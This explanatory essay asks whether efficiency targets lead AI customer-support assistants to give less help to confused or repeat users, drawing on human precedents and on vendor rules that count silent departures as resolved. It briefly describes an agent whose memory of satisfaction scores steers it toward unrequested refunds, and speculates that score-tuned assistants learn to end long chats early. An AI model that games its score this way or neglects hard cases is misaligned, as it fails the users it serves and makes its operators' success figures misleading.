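# Do efficiency targets lead AI assistants to give less help to the users who need it most?

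## The users, the assistants and the figures they are judged by

A customer-support assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers customers' questions and solves their problems by chat, email or phone. Companies and public agencies use these assistants to handle contacts before human staff do, and judge the assistants mostly by averages: how long a contact takes, what share of contacts reach a human, and what share end in a solution. A high-need user is one who needs more time, questions or explanation than most to get the same problem solved, perhaps because the user is confused or long-winded, or has come back with a problem that an earlier contact left unsolved. Such users tend to worsen the averages. A company or agency that tries to improve these averages may therefore end up, knowingly or not, with an assistant that gives high-need users less help.

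Suppose a phone company charges two customers, Irene and Tomas, twice for March, and owes each of them the same refund. Irene reports the double charge and asks for the refund in one sentence. Tomas writes ten messages. He starts with a card that a shop declined, moves on to a change of address in January, pastes in half a bank statement, and first mentions the second charge in his seventh message. In the eighth, he says that he wrote about all this two weeks ago and that the assistant told him the charge would disappear by itself. His new chat is therefore a repeat contact, and the two chats make up one episode.

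Tomas is somewhat unusual. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) measured 4,000 real chats with the card-delivery assistant of Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers. The median customer sent three messages totaling 19 words, and about a quarter sent a single message. A customer who sent ten messages was at the 95th percentile.

### What a support assistant consists of

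*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank builds its assistants. A language model does the reading and writing. Before each reply, the software gives it instructions on role, tone and legal limits; routines, which are the staff's written procedures turned into ordered steps; reply templates; descriptions of the available tools; and running notes on what the conversation has established so far. There are typically five to fifteen tools, which are small programs that fetch a customer's record, check a delivery or reissue a card. The model calls a tool, reads the result and decides on the next step, repeating this until it has finished the task, failed at it or needs something more from the user.

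Many assistants also search a knowledge base, a store of help articles and policies, and write their answers from the passages they find. They can also transfer the user to a human, which is called a handoff. Nubank's assistants do this when a case falls outside their routines, when they cannot fetch the data they need, or when they have low confidence in their drafted reply.

Irene's sentence leads the assistant straight to the billing record and the refund tool, while Tomas's first message leads it to an article about declined cards. The help users get also depends on what the assistant is permitted to do. The first version of Nubank's card-delivery assistant could only search the knowledge base and transfer the customer, while later versions could send out a new card themselves. An assistant with no refund tool might explain double billing to Irene perfectly and still be unable to refund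 her.

### What the operating figures count

Operators do not all calculate these figures in the same way, but the usual formulas are as follows.

| Figure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Handle time | (talk time + hold time + follow-up work) ÷ contacts answered |
| Containment rate | contacts that end without reaching a human ÷ contacts with the assistant |
| Deflection rate | requests that never reach a human ÷ all attempts to get help |
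| Self-service rate | sessions completed without the user asking for a human ÷ all sessions |
| Resolution rate | contacts that the operator counts as solved ÷ contacts that the assistant handled |
| First-contact resolution | cases solved at the first contact ÷ all cases |
| Satisfaction score | sum of ratings from 1 to 5 ÷ number of ratings |
| Net Promoter Score | percentage of replies at 9 or 10 − percentage of replies from 0 to 6 |

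Handle time covers the contact and the paperwork after it. TechTarget's *Average handle time (AHT)* explains that the wait before anyone answers does not count. For chat and email, the formula usually leaves out hold time too. Microsoft, which sells a tool for building assistants, uses the name "average handle time" for the median time from the start of a session to its resolution. An eighteen-minute contact like Tomas's would raise a mean but leave a median roughly unchanged. Either way, the figure describes single contacts and does not show whether the refund arrived. A problem that takes twenty minutes gives a handle time of twenty minutes if it is dealt with in one chat, but five if it is spread over four.

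Containment, deflection and self-service all describe support without a human, and people often use the words interchangeably. Containment is measured only over contacts with the assistant. Fin's *AI Resolution Rate*, a guide from a company that sells assistants, points out that a customer who gets a vague answer and leaves without pressing further counts as contained. Deflection is measured over a wider base. Decagon, another vendor, says the rate should be the number of requests solved without a human divided by all attempts to get help, including searches of the help centre, so 6,500 solved requests out of 10,000 attempts make 65%. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* describes a looser practice, in which someone who opens the chat window, reads an article and closes the window counts as a deflection whether or not the problem was solved.

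Self-service rate also considers completion, but its definition varies slightly even within Nubank. Gupta and colleagues count support needs that the customer settled without escalation, while Alcobaça and colleagues count sessions. A need that takes three sessions is one case under the first definition and three under the second.

Resolution rate comes closest to what a user would care about. In *What is AI resolution rate and how to measure it*, written for the vendor Zendesk, Marshall gives the example of an assistant that handles 200 requests and fully resolves 150, for a rate of 75%. Vendors define "resolves" differently, and Fin estimates that these differences can move the reported rate by 20 to 30 percentage points. Even a strict definition leaves out how much time and patience the user needed to get the solution.

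Microsoft counts a case as a first-contact resolution if the first interaction solved it and the user did not return within seven days. *How to Measure Contact Center Performance* (2019), guidance from the US General Services Administration, sets a goal of 90% for this measure. Tomas's first chat, two weeks ago, did not solve his problem, so nothing the assistant does for him now can make his case one that was resolved on first contact. But because he stayed away for more than seven days, an operator using Microsoft's window could have counted that chat as a success.

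The remaining two figures come from asking the user. For satisfaction, Microsoft averages ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, while GSA uses the share of contacts rated 4 or 5, with 90% again as the goal. If everyone answers 3, the average is 3 and the share of good ratings is zero. If half answer 1 and half answer 5, the average is still 3, but the share is 50%. The Net Promoter Score is based on asking customers how likely they are to recommend the company, from 0 to 10. Bain, the consultancy behind it, calls those who answer 9 or 10 promoters and those who answer 0 to 6 detractors. Support teams often ask the question right after a contact and call the result the transactional score. If better service moves a user's answer from 0 to 6, the user is still a detractor and the score does not change. The score also leaves out users who ignore the survey.

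Satisfaction can also diverge from resolution. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. Customers rated chats handled by the AI alone lower than chats handled by human staff, but they came back at a statistically indistinguishable rate. The study suggests that customers were probably reacting to the AI's manner. At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues describe a usual trade-off between satisfaction and self-service. An operator can raise satisfaction by sending hard cases and frustrated users directly to humans, but this lowers the self-service rate. The trade-off does not always occur, however. When the bank later switched models, Alcobaça and colleagues measured a rise of 8.82 points in self-service with no significant change in the transactional score.

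### Effort and help

Effort is what the assistant spends on a user: turns, words, computation, tool calls, clarifying questions and handoffs. Help is the change the assistant brings about in the user's situation. For Irene and Tomas, help means the refund. Handle time measures effort, and containment records only the absence of a handoff, which is one costly kind of effort. Resolution rate and first-contact resolution are meant to measure help, using whatever rule the operator has chosen for "solved".

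More effort by an assistant does not reliably give users more help. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, built 2,500 complaint scenarios in which a simulated customer reveals the story gradually. The assistants could keep up a polite, cooperative conversation while learning little and making little progress. Having a model criticise and rewrite its own replies, which takes extra computation, consistently lowered its scores for handling the complaint fairly. Offers of compensation were not a reliable sign of help either. Qwen3-32B made its first offer in its opening turn in 92% of conversations, when the customer had disclosed less than a fifth of the story.

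Equal effort can mean very unequal help. If Irene and Tomas are each allowed three turns, Irene has her refund after the first, while Tomas has talked about a declined card, an address and a bank statement and still has nothing. He gets no benefit from the assistant's effort until it recognises that there is a second charge, which takes about seven turns. Any uniform limit of at least one turn but fewer than about seven would therefore get Irene her refund and leave Tomas without one. A good clarifying question in the second turn, such as which charge looks wrong, might reduce the number he needs to three or four. Word counts in a log would not be enough to tell whether the assistant had served the two equally well, even if Tomas had received five times as many words as Irene.

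### Why a user might get less help

Suppose Tomas leaves without his refund. The operator may have set a rule that cut him off, the assistant may have learned to cut off people like him, or it may have failed to understand him.

An operator's rule is the easiest of these to find, because someone wrote it down. Gupta and colleagues list "conciseness budgets" among the changes they made to Nubank's card-delivery assistant, to curb wordy replies. They report no harm to high-need users from this, and the same series of revisions added frustration detection and an early handoff, which ought to help someone in Tomas's position. Still, a tight budget that applies to everybody is a uniform allowance of the kind just described, and an assistant can obey it without being biased against anyone.

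Habits come from tuning, the further training that fits a general model to a particular job, often by scoring its replies and reinforcing those that score well. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a live support chat assistant trained in this way. Experts found at least one consultation error in 9.3% of its interactions, against 25.9% in the control group, and the largest gain was a drop in actions unrelated to the customer's needs. That reward favoured helpful behaviour, but others may not. In a test scenario from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a service agent consults a memory of which past actions earned a satisfaction score of 90 or more. Refunds did so 99.5% of the time and explaining the policy 2% of the time. A customer then asks what the exchange policy is. No instruction tells the agent to give refunds, but the success rates in its memory favour doing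 so. This agent learns through its memory rather than through training, but scores shape its habits in a similar way, and an assistant scored on keeping chats short might learn to end them early with people who ramble.

Assistants are also less able to answer questions that arrive in pieces. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, put 750 questions that require several facts to ten language models, either whole or one clue at a time, with the models searching a body of documents for evidence. Over 1.5 million simulated conversations, giving the clues one by one lowered answer quality by an average of 11.7% when the search used everything the user had written so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest message. In some cases the conversational wording led the search to the wrong documents, and in others the model failed to combine the right ones. *LLMs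 Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that spreading an instruction over just two messages was enough to make models less reliable. The simulated users in both studies were tidier than Tomas, giving one relevant piece at a time, so the size of the loss with real users who ramble is uncertain.

The models in those two experiments lost track of the conversation even though nobody was trying to cut handle time or keep users away from staff. An efficiency target can make an assistant less helpful only through the instructions its operator writes or the score used to tune it. Evidence that confused users get worse help from an assistant therefore does not by itself show that its operator's targets are to blame.

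The operator can test whether a rule is responsible by lifting it and seeing whether Tomas gets his refund. The other two explanations are that the model cannot follow his ten messages and that it has learned to cut long chats short. Telling these apart requires giving the same model, as it was before tuning, both the ten messages and a version shortened to Irene's single sentence. If it also fails on the ten messages, the weakness was there before tuning. Trying the short version on the tuned model alone would not be enough, because the model could succeed under either explanation.

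Such a weakness may still be curable. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained fairly small models to treat details spread over several turns as they would treat the same details in one message. The models reached 92 to 100% of their single-message performance. An operator could know of such a remedy and decline it because the gain in its average figures would be too small to justify the work. The efficiency target would then explain why the weakness persisted, but not how it arose.

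## Why averages reward neglecting hard cases, and what happened when people were judged by them

An operator can greatly improve its averages by giving up on the users who are hardest to help. Suppose 100 users contact a support desk, and 80 of them make plain requests like Irene's, which take 4 minutes each. The desk solves 90% of these. The other 20 users are confused, like Tomas. The desk can spend 15 minutes on each of them and solve 70% of their problems, or cut them off after 3 minutes and solve 10%.

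| | Full effort for everyone | Confused users cut short |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on plain users | 320 | 320 |
| Minutes spent on confused users | 300 | 60 |
| Total minutes | 620 | 380 |
| Plain cases solved | 72 | 72 |
| Confused cases solved | 14 | 2 |
| Total cases solved | 86 | 74 |
| Average handle time (minutes) | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Cases solved per minute | 0.139 | 0.195 |

Cutting confused users short raises the number of cases solved per minute by about 40% and reduces the average handle time by more than a third. Plain users notice no difference, but a confused user's chance of a solution drops from 70% to 10%. The resolution rate also falls, from 86% to 74%, so an operator that cared only about that rate would keep up the full effort. But an operator that wanted the shortest possible handle time with a resolution rate of at least 70% would choose the second column.

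Full effort gives each confused user 12 more minutes and adds 0.6 of a solved case, or 0.05 a minute. Extra effort raises cases solved per minute only if it solves cases faster than the desk's current average, which is 0.195 a minute when the desk cuts confused users short. By the same reasoning, the desk would raise its average further by not talking to confused users at all, since it would solve 0.225 cases a minute with the plain users alone.

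More generally, suppose a desk has a fixed number of minutes, and let p(e) be the share of a group's problems that it solves by spending e minutes on each member. To solve as many cases as possible, the desk shifts minutes between groups until one more minute per user would raise the chance of a solution equally in every group it serves, which means the slope p′(e) is the same for all of them. A group whose chance of a solution never rises that much per minute gets no time. The desk divides its minutes by how many more cases they would solve, without considering how badly a user needs the refund.

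Confusion itself does not determine who gets less help either. If one good clarifying question let the desk solve 70% of confused cases, at 3 minutes per case, the desk would solve about 0.23 cases per minute. That is slightly more than it solves per minute with plain users, so the same target would then reward helping confused users first.

There is a reasonable case for cutting people short when staff time is scarce, because it frees 240 minutes. If other users are waiting, the desk can see about 163 users in 620 minutes and solve about 121 cases, compared with 86 at full effort. Whether this is better overall depends on how much a solution matters to the 18 confused users in every 100 who now leave without one, and on whether they come back.

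### Work that an employer can only partly measure

The desk in this example at least counts its solved cases correctly. Employers often cannot measure everything they want from their staff, and *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines the effects of basing pay on the part they can measure. One of its examples is paying teachers by test scores, which critics feared would crowd out curiosity and creative thinking.

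Applied to a support desk, their model has an agent who divides attention between speed and understanding the caller. The burden on the agent depends only on total attention. Some work is agreeable, so the agent will do a certain amount for a fixed wage and needs a further reward only for work beyond that. The employer can measure speed, with some error, but not understanding, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus, α, for each unit of measured speed.

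Any positive bonus now leads the agent to put all their attention into speed. Attention takes the same effort wherever the agent directs it, but the agent earns α for each unit put into speed and nothing for understanding. If a call is worthless without some understanding, the employer does best to set α at zero. The agent will still do as much work as they find agreeable, and will be willing to divide it as the employer asks because no division pays more than another. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a homeowner who can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not their courtesy or attention to detail. The result holds even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

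Matters are less extreme when the two tasks do not draw on exactly the same attention. The best bonus is then

α = (Bₛ − BᵤCₛᵤ/Cᵤᵤ) ÷ (1 + rσ²(Cₛₛ − Cₛᵤ²/Cᵤᵤ)).

Bₛ and Bᵤ are the values to the employer of a little more speed and a little more understanding. The agent's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the variance of the error in measuring speed. Cₛₛ and Cᵤᵤ measure how steeply the agent's cost rises as each task gets more attention. Cₛᵤ measures how work on one task changes the cost of the other, and it is positive if hurrying makes it harder to understand the caller. A positive Cₛᵤ lowers the best bonus and can push it below zero, because the employer can encourage understanding only by making speed less rewarding. Cₛᵤ could be negative if understanding a problem makes it easier for the agent to work quickly. The best bonus is then higher, and paying for speed would improve both speed and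 understanding.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend grouping easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and the rest into another with weak ones. A phone company could pay one team per call to handle address changes and pay another a fixed wage to handle disputed bills.

### Creaming and parking in employment programmes

Programmes that help unemployed people find work provide some of the best evidence on how organisations respond to such targets. Researchers in that field use "creaming" to mean favouring clients who are easy to get into work, and "parking" to mean neglecting those who are hard to. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, a US programme that began in 1982, more than 600 local centres offered poor people training and help finding a job. The federal government set targets for the share of trainees in work and for their wages, measured either when they left the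 programme or 13 weeks later. A centre that did well could add as much as 20 to 30% to its regular budget.

The help a programme gives a person is Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is what they earn after it and Y₀ is what they would have earned without it. The targets depended on Y₁ alone, so a centre got full credit for a trainee who would have found the same job anyway.

Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, gathered the evidence on how centres responded. They cite an estimate by Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond that 61.6% of trainees in Tennessee would have found jobs if eligible people had joined at random, compared with the 70.7% who did. This suggests modest creaming (favouring applicants who are likely to find jobs), although part of the gap may come from who chose to apply. Data from four centres partly address this problem because they separate the stages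 of joining. Staff have the most influence between acceptance and enrolment, and at that stage people who were black, came from poorer families, had not finished high school or had no recent job were less likely to enrol.

In Corpus Christi, Texas, however, caseworkers favoured the applicants with the lowest expected earnings, against their centre's financial interest. Heckman and colleagues attribute this to a preference for helping the most disadvantaged. This was only one centre, and the programme's rules may have made the choice easier, since bonuses went into a centre's budget and could not go to its staff.

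Creaming also seems to have reduced total earnings very little. In an experiment at 16 centres, researchers randomly assigned accepted applicants to the programme or to a control group kept out of it for 18 months. Heckman and colleagues compared the two groups' earnings at each percentile, assuming that the programme did not change anyone's rank. Among women, the gain was zero up to the 20th percentile and fairly constant from there to the 90th. Choosing the better prospects within that upper range would therefore have made little difference to the total gain, while serving only the bottom fifth would have raised earnings very little. On this evidence, the objection to creaming has to be that it is unfair. A later version of the analysis, by Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), suggests that creaming may have slightly increased efficiency.

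The bigger failure was that hitting the targets had little to do with helping people. Heckman and colleagues sorted trainees into 43 overlapping groups by age, education and other traits, and checked whether the groups with the best short-term results also gained most over 18 or 30 months. In many comparisons, groups with better short-term results tended to gain less. In one of the others, hourly wages on leaving the programme accounted for only about 3% of the variation in earnings gains. One possible reason is that training leads some people into further study, which lowers their earnings at first. Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, emphasise creaming more. Most of the evidence they review concerns how targets fail to increase a programme's average benefit but do induce creaming and other strategic behaviour. Both accounts can be true, because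 centres can cream a good deal without much effect on total earnings.

Targets can also become stricter as they pass down a chain of contracts. In Cook County, Illinois, the training centre's managers demanded much better results from their contractors than the state demanded of the centre, in case some contractors fell short.

Britain tried to remove the incentive to cream by paying more for clients who were harder to place. Its Work Programme, which started in 2011, hired mainly private companies to find jobs for the long-term unemployed and paid them mostly by results, once a client had been in work for three or six months. The government sorted clients into nine groups by the type of benefit they had been claiming, and set different prices for different groups. *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes* (Carter and Whitworth, 2015) reports that the official evaluation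 still found creaming and parking. One subcontractor described a traffic-light system in which green clients came in once or twice a week, amber clients had some activity at least once a fortnight, and red clients might get one phone call a month.

Carter and Whitworth blame the breadth of the payment groups. They used a household survey to find 528 people who resembled the programme's clients, followed them for about a year, and estimated each person's chance of moving into lasting work. About 37% of the tenth with the best estimated chances moved into lasting work, compared with less than 2% of the tenth with the worst. Nearly all of this variation was within the payment groups, so a company could expect the same fee for two people with very different prospects. The survey shows how strong the incentive was, but the evidence that companies acted on it comes from interviews and official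 evaluations. They also caution that some clients got little help because no provider could have done much about their poor health or a local shortage of jobs.

### Pupils far from the pass mark

When schools are judged by how many pupils pass, they have the most incentive to help pupils who are close to the pass mark. If the mark is 60, a pupil who improves from 58 to 61 adds one to the school's count of passes. A pupil who improves from 20 to 45 adds nothing, and neither does one who improves from 75 to 95.

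Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, studied Chicago's public schools after two such reforms, one by the school district in 1996 and the other under the federal No Child Left Behind Act in 2002. Both produced noteworthy gains in reading and mathematics among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest. They also quote a press account in which staff were told to "cross off the kids who would never pass", then cross off those who would pass if they took the test the next day, and work with whoever was left.

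The reforms brought the weakest pupils in Chicago no comparable gain, though these pupils did not necessarily learn less than before. A resolution rate, like a pass mark, does not count partial progress. If an assistant helps Tomas find the second charge but does not get him the refund, the rate gives it no credit for bringing him most of the way.

### Speed and quality in call centres

Call-centre work is the closest human equivalent of what support assistants do. In *Staffing, Routing, and Payment to Trade off Speed and Quality*, Zhan and Ward (2019) point out that most mathematical models for designing service centres assume that staff work at fixed rates, whereas people may change their pace in response to incentives. An operator that pays for speed should therefore expect faster work, and has to consider what its agents will sacrifice to achieve it.

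Until 2011, agents at one Dutch telephone company had annual appraisals in which handle time and customer satisfaction usually counted most. From April of that year, many of them could earn a quarterly bonus of up to 12% of their wages, based only on customer ratings (their Net Promoter Scores) and not on speed. The company collected the ratings by calling back customers at random, and agents could not tell which calls it would choose. Clemens and Sauermann (2025), in *Making the right call*, compared agents eligible for the individual bonus with those who were not, over the nine months before the change and the nine months after.

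On average, the bonus did not improve the scores. More skilled agents earned higher scores without slowing down. Less skilled agents spent longer on each call, but their scores did not rise. Clemens and Sauermann suggest that these agents either tried for the bonus and failed or worked more slowly once speed no longer counted. If an operator drops a speed target, calls may therefore get longer without callers getting more help, at least when staff do not know what to do with the extra time. The study does not show how confused callers in particular fared.

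*The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* describes an online experiment in which participants played call-centre agents deciding whether to keep working on a request or pass it to the next level of support. They earned a bonus for each request they resolved, and some faced a penalty for each transfer, which resembles a containment target. Their decisions were generally sensible, but they overreacted to the penalty and held on to too many requests.

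### Sprint and its frequent callers

In June 2007 the US mobile operator Sprint began writing to between 1,000 and 1,200 customers to end their contracts because they called customer service too often. According to Fox News' *Sprint hangs up on high maintenance customers*, together they had been making about 40,000 calls a month, 40 to 50 times as many per person as the average customer. A spokeswoman said some had called hundreds of times a month about problems Sprint believed it had solved. Others had repeatedly asked for information about other people's accounts. Sprint waived their final balances and gave them 30 days to move their numbers elsewhere.

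Sprint would not say what share of its calls came from these customers, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. The dismissed customers averaged 33 to 40 calls a month each. If that was 40 to 50 times the norm, an ordinary customer called once a month or slightly less, and Sprint's 53 million customers made between 35 and 53 million calls a month. The dismissed customers accounted for about one call in a thousand, so their departure can hardly have shortened anyone else's wait.

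Some of them may have had good reason to call. ABC News' *Disconnected* (2007) cites a woman on a forum for Sprint users who said that the company had failed for six months to fix a recurring monthly billing error, and that any excess calls were due to transfers and necessary call-backs. This is only one customer's account, but Sprint's chief service officer, Bob Johnson, later described a system in which this could easily happen. He told Lev-Ram (2008), in *Sprint tries to clean up customer service mess*, that billing errors were the most common reason for calling, that a billing problem took four to six calls to solve, and that the company used to pay agents according to their average handle time. An agent would therefore have looked efficient for ending a call quickly, even if the customer then had to keep calling and looked demanding as a result.

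In February 2008 Sprint stopped judging its agents by handle time and began judging them by first-call resolution. *Sprint’s dreadful customer service is CEO Hesse’s No. 1 priority* (Lev-Ram, 2008) reported that the chief executive, Dan Hesse, accepted that some calls would take longer as a result. By June, first-call resolution and customer satisfaction had improved for four months in a row. Sprint had meanwhile introduced a simpler price plan and moved all its customers to one billing system, which would also have reduced billing problems, so it is impossible to say how much the new measure contributed. *Sprint Goes From Customer Satisfaction Laggard to Leader*, in the trade magazine destinationCRM, later reported that first-call resolution had risen by a third and calls per subscriber had fallen by 39%, but it credited new performance-management software.

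### What protects people who are hard to help

Johnson's four to six calls suggest one remedy: adding up all the time a case takes. Suppose everyone in the 100-user example keeps coming back until the desk solves their problem, with the same chance of success each time. Helping a confused user then takes about 21 minutes in total if the desk allows 15 minutes per contact, and 30 minutes if it allows 3. For all 100 cases, the desk needs about 784 minutes at full effort and about 956 if it cuts people short. Average handle time per contact makes cutting people short look faster, at 3.3 minutes compared with 6.7 for full effort. A manager who counts repeat contacts as part of the original case will see that the shorter contacts take more time overall.

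This works only if nearly everyone comes back. If one user in ten gives up after each failed contact, cutting people short again solves slightly more cases per minute (0.134 against 0.129). The advantage will look even larger to an operator that counts those who give up as helped.

Adjusting targets for difficulty is another remedy, but the adjustment may have to be large. In the original example, without repeat contacts, full effort gives the better score per minute only if a solved confused case counts for more than about 4.2 plain ones. The US training programme let states adjust each centre's targets for the local economy and the kinds of people it served, which may be one reason creaming there was modest. The British programme adjusted its prices too crudely to have the same effect. Carter and Whitworth propose grouping clients by their estimated chance of finding work, as Australia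 does, though they note that Australia has repeatedly had to revise its system in response to parking and gaming.

The caseworkers in Corpus Christi needed no such adjustment, because they wanted to help the people with the poorest prospects. Professional norms like theirs are probably more effective where pay does not depend on a target. A Sprint agent would have lost money by spending half an hour sorting out a bill.

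### What carries over to software

The arithmetic of the 100-user example applies to an AI assistant as much as to a person. If an assistant's score divides solved cases by time or cost, and that score influences its behavior, it can come to neglect hard cases without any laziness or ill will.

The argument from scarcity is much weaker for an AI assistant. When a human agent cuts Tomas short, the next caller gets through sooner. An assistant can usually hold other conversations at the same time, so ending one early mostly just saves the operator money. In the example, full effort takes 20 minutes of the desk's time for each additional case solved. If a human agent costs 50 cents a minute and an assistant 2 cents, the additional case costs $10 with the human and 40 cents with the assistant. Many problems are worth 40 cents to a company but not $10. Scarcity still matters when the assistant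 has to hand a user over to a human, because the human staff still have a queue.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also needs adapting to AI assistants. Its agent has limited attention and wants to be paid for using more of it. An assistant has no wage to maximise, and giving Irene attention leaves no less for Tomas. But a cap on words or turns creates a similar conflict within a single conversation, because the assistant may have to choose between asking a clarifying question and giving an answer. The model's advice to leave the measured task unrewarded applies directly, since an operator can leave speed out of its tuning score without making the assistant work any less.

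Software does not get tired either, so a user explaining the same thing for the third time need not get a weary reply. But patience alone may achieve no more than the less skilled Dutch agents' longer calls did.

Norms may be the greatest difference between human staff and an AI assistant. The US programme had more than 600 centres, and the staff of at least one of them went against the incentive. A company that uses one assistant for all its customers has no such variety. If tuning has taught the assistant to give up on confused users, it will tend to do so in every conversation, though a correction would reach every conversation just as quickly.

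## How users who give up come to be counted as helped

In the 100-user example, cutting confused users short lowers the resolution rate from 86% to 74%. The operator should take that drop as a warning, but it will see the drop only if it knows which problems the desk solved. Often it has to infer this from what users do next, and a common rule is to count a problem as solved if the user receives an answer and then goes quiet.

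Suppose the desk uses this rule and cuts short its conversations with the 20 confused users, leaving 18 of them without a solution. If 15 of those 18 leave without complaining, and everyone else with an unsolved problem complains, the desk counts 89 cases as solved. These are the 74 it actually solved and the 15 users who left without complaining.

| | Full effort for everyone | Confused users cut short |
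|---|---|---|
| Cases solved | 86 | 74 |
| Unsolved users who leave silently | 0 | 15 |
| Measured resolution rate | 86% | 89% |
| True resolution rate | 86% | 74% |

The measured rate rises here partly because the example assumes that nobody leaves silently after full effort. Let s be the share of confused users with unsolved problems who leave silently when the desk cuts them short, and t the share who do so after full effort. The measured rates are then 74 + 18s and 86 + 6t, so cutting users short raises the measured rate only if s is greater than (2 + t)/3. If t is zero, more than 12 of the 18 have to leave silently. If s and t are equal, the measured rate cannot rise, but it can still hide most of the damage. If five in six leave silently in both cases, the measured rate falls from 91% to 89%, so the operator sees a drop of 2 points instead of 12. Many operators would accept that in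 return for cutting handle time by more than a third.

### Leaving without a word

When a caller gives up and hangs up, the phone system records it, but a chat customer can just stop typing. The software then receives no more messages, just as it would if the customer were satisfied or had gone to look for a bank statement. *The Co-Production of Service* (2020), a study of messaging at a telecommunications company, notes that customers can even leave the queue silently before an agent has replied, and cites earlier work by Castellanos and colleagues on this behaviour.

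Missing these departures makes users look more patient than they are. A standard queueing model, Erlang-A, assumes that each customer will wait for a random time and then leave. *Graph-based Modeling and Simulation of Emergency Services Communication Systems* (2024) estimates the rate at which waiting callers give up as

θ = share of callers who abandon ÷ average wait.

If 10% of users leave and the average wait is 5 minutes, θ is 0.02 a minute, so the average user would wait 50 minutes before giving up. If the operator notices only half of the departures, it will calculate that the average user would wait 100 minutes.

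People who give up also shorten the queue for everyone else. The same paper cites a busy call centre where the average speed of answer, which is the time callers wait for an agent, fell from 8.8 seconds to 3.7 because 3.1% of callers hung up. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) criticises the usual assumption that callers who give up never return. It studies call centres for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, where callers abandoned an average of 54.5% of calls. People who need food benefits cannot get them from another provider, so those who hang up may call again and lengthen the queue later.

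### How three vendors would count Tomas's first chat

Fin, Zendesk and Salesforce all publish rules for counting what their assistants achieve. Salesforce (2026) reports that it completed its purchase of Fin, formerly Intercom, on September 10, 2026, but the two companies' rules still differ.

Suppose Tomas left his first chat without replying, once the assistant had told him that the extra charge would disappear by itself.

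Fin would count this as a resolution. Intercom's help page says a conversation is resolved if the customer confirms that Fin's last answer helped, or leaves without asking for anything more. The second case is called an "assumed resolution". It includes customers who leave because the answer frustrated them, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes them to a human first. A user in the forum thread *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* says Fin assumes a resolution after 24 hours without a reply. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Fin cancels the resolution, even if the billing period has ended. This rule does not cover Tomas, because he opened a new chat.

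Fin does not count a conversation as resolved when the user goes silent after a clarifying question. If Fin had asked Tomas which charge looked wrong and he had then left, the vendor would have earned nothing. Because Fin gave him a wrong answer instead, his leaving counts as a resolution, and the vendor earns 99 cents.

Under Zendesk's pricing guide, which predates a change in May 2026, a chat counts as resolved only after 72 hours of inactivity. An AI model must also judge the reply relevant, and the chat must have ended in one of several accepted ways, such as positive feedback or a shared help article. Robylon (2026), another vendor, reports that Zendesk's advanced messaging assistants evaluate a conversation two hours after its first message by default. Tomas's chat could easily pass the relevance check, because the reply was about his double charge and only his next bill would show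 that it was wrong. Zendesk counts conversations, not users, so his second chat would be a separate case.

Salesforce has two sets of definitions. On its help site, it counts any interaction that ends without a handoff as a resolution, and reserves "abandon" for people who leave before asking a question. Tomas would therefore count as resolved, though not in Salesforce's separate count of resolutions that customers have confirmed. *Monitor Agent Metrics and Scores*, a training page for Salesforce's Agentforce software, classifies a session that times out as abandoned and one that ends at the user's request as deflected. On that dashboard, Tomas's result could depend on whether he ended the chat or let it time out.

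| | Fin | Zendesk | Salesforce Agentforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denominator | Conversations that Fin had a chance to answer | All conversations with the assistant | All sessions |
| Main success figure | Customer confirms the answer or asks for nothing more | Assistant handles a meaningful request without a human | Session ends without escalation |
| Waiting period | 24 hours, according to a forum user | 72 hours in the older guide | 2 hours by default, then abandoned |
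| Effect of a later contact | Cancels the resolution only in the same conversation | A new conversation counts separately | A new session counts separately |

Keeping abandonment separate can make a weak assistant much easier to spot. Salesforce's training page describes a fictional resort whose assistant for booking water activities has a deflection rate of about 32% and an abandonment rate of about 38%. For general questions, the rates are about 65% and 8%. If the resort counted both outcomes as successes, the scores would be nearly equal, at about 70% for booking and 73% for general questions. With the figures separated, the manager finds and corrects an ambiguous instruction in the booking assistant.

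### Two rates that rose in 2026

In summer 2026 Fin removed some conversations from the denominator of its resolution rate. Sher's *Update to Fin performance metrics* gives the example of a company with 1,000 conversations a month. Fin was active in 750 of them, had a chance to answer in 500 and resolved 250. The old rate was 250 ÷ 750, or 33%, and the new rate is 250 ÷ 500, or 50%. New accounts got the new definition from June 25, and existing accounts got it during the first eight days of July.

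There is a good reason for the change, since conversations that an operator's rules send straight to staff don't show how well Fin answers questions. Fin still reports an automation rate, which divides resolutions by all conversations and stays at 25% in the example. But the new denominator leaves out customers who ask for a human before asking a question, as Tomas might well do the second time.

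It also lets an operator raise the rate by keeping a difficult topic away from the assistant. Suppose 100 of the 500 conversations are about disputed bills and Fin resolves 10 of them. If the operator sends all 100 to staff, the resolution rate rises to 240 ÷ 400, or 60%, while the automation rate falls to 24%. Those customers may be better off with a human, but the assistant has not improved.

Comparing Fin's resolution rates over time requires the same care. An earlier Intercom post gave an average of 67%, and Salesforce's September announcement gave 76%. Fin's reported improvement of about one percentage point a month could explain some of the difference, but the two averages may also use different denominators.

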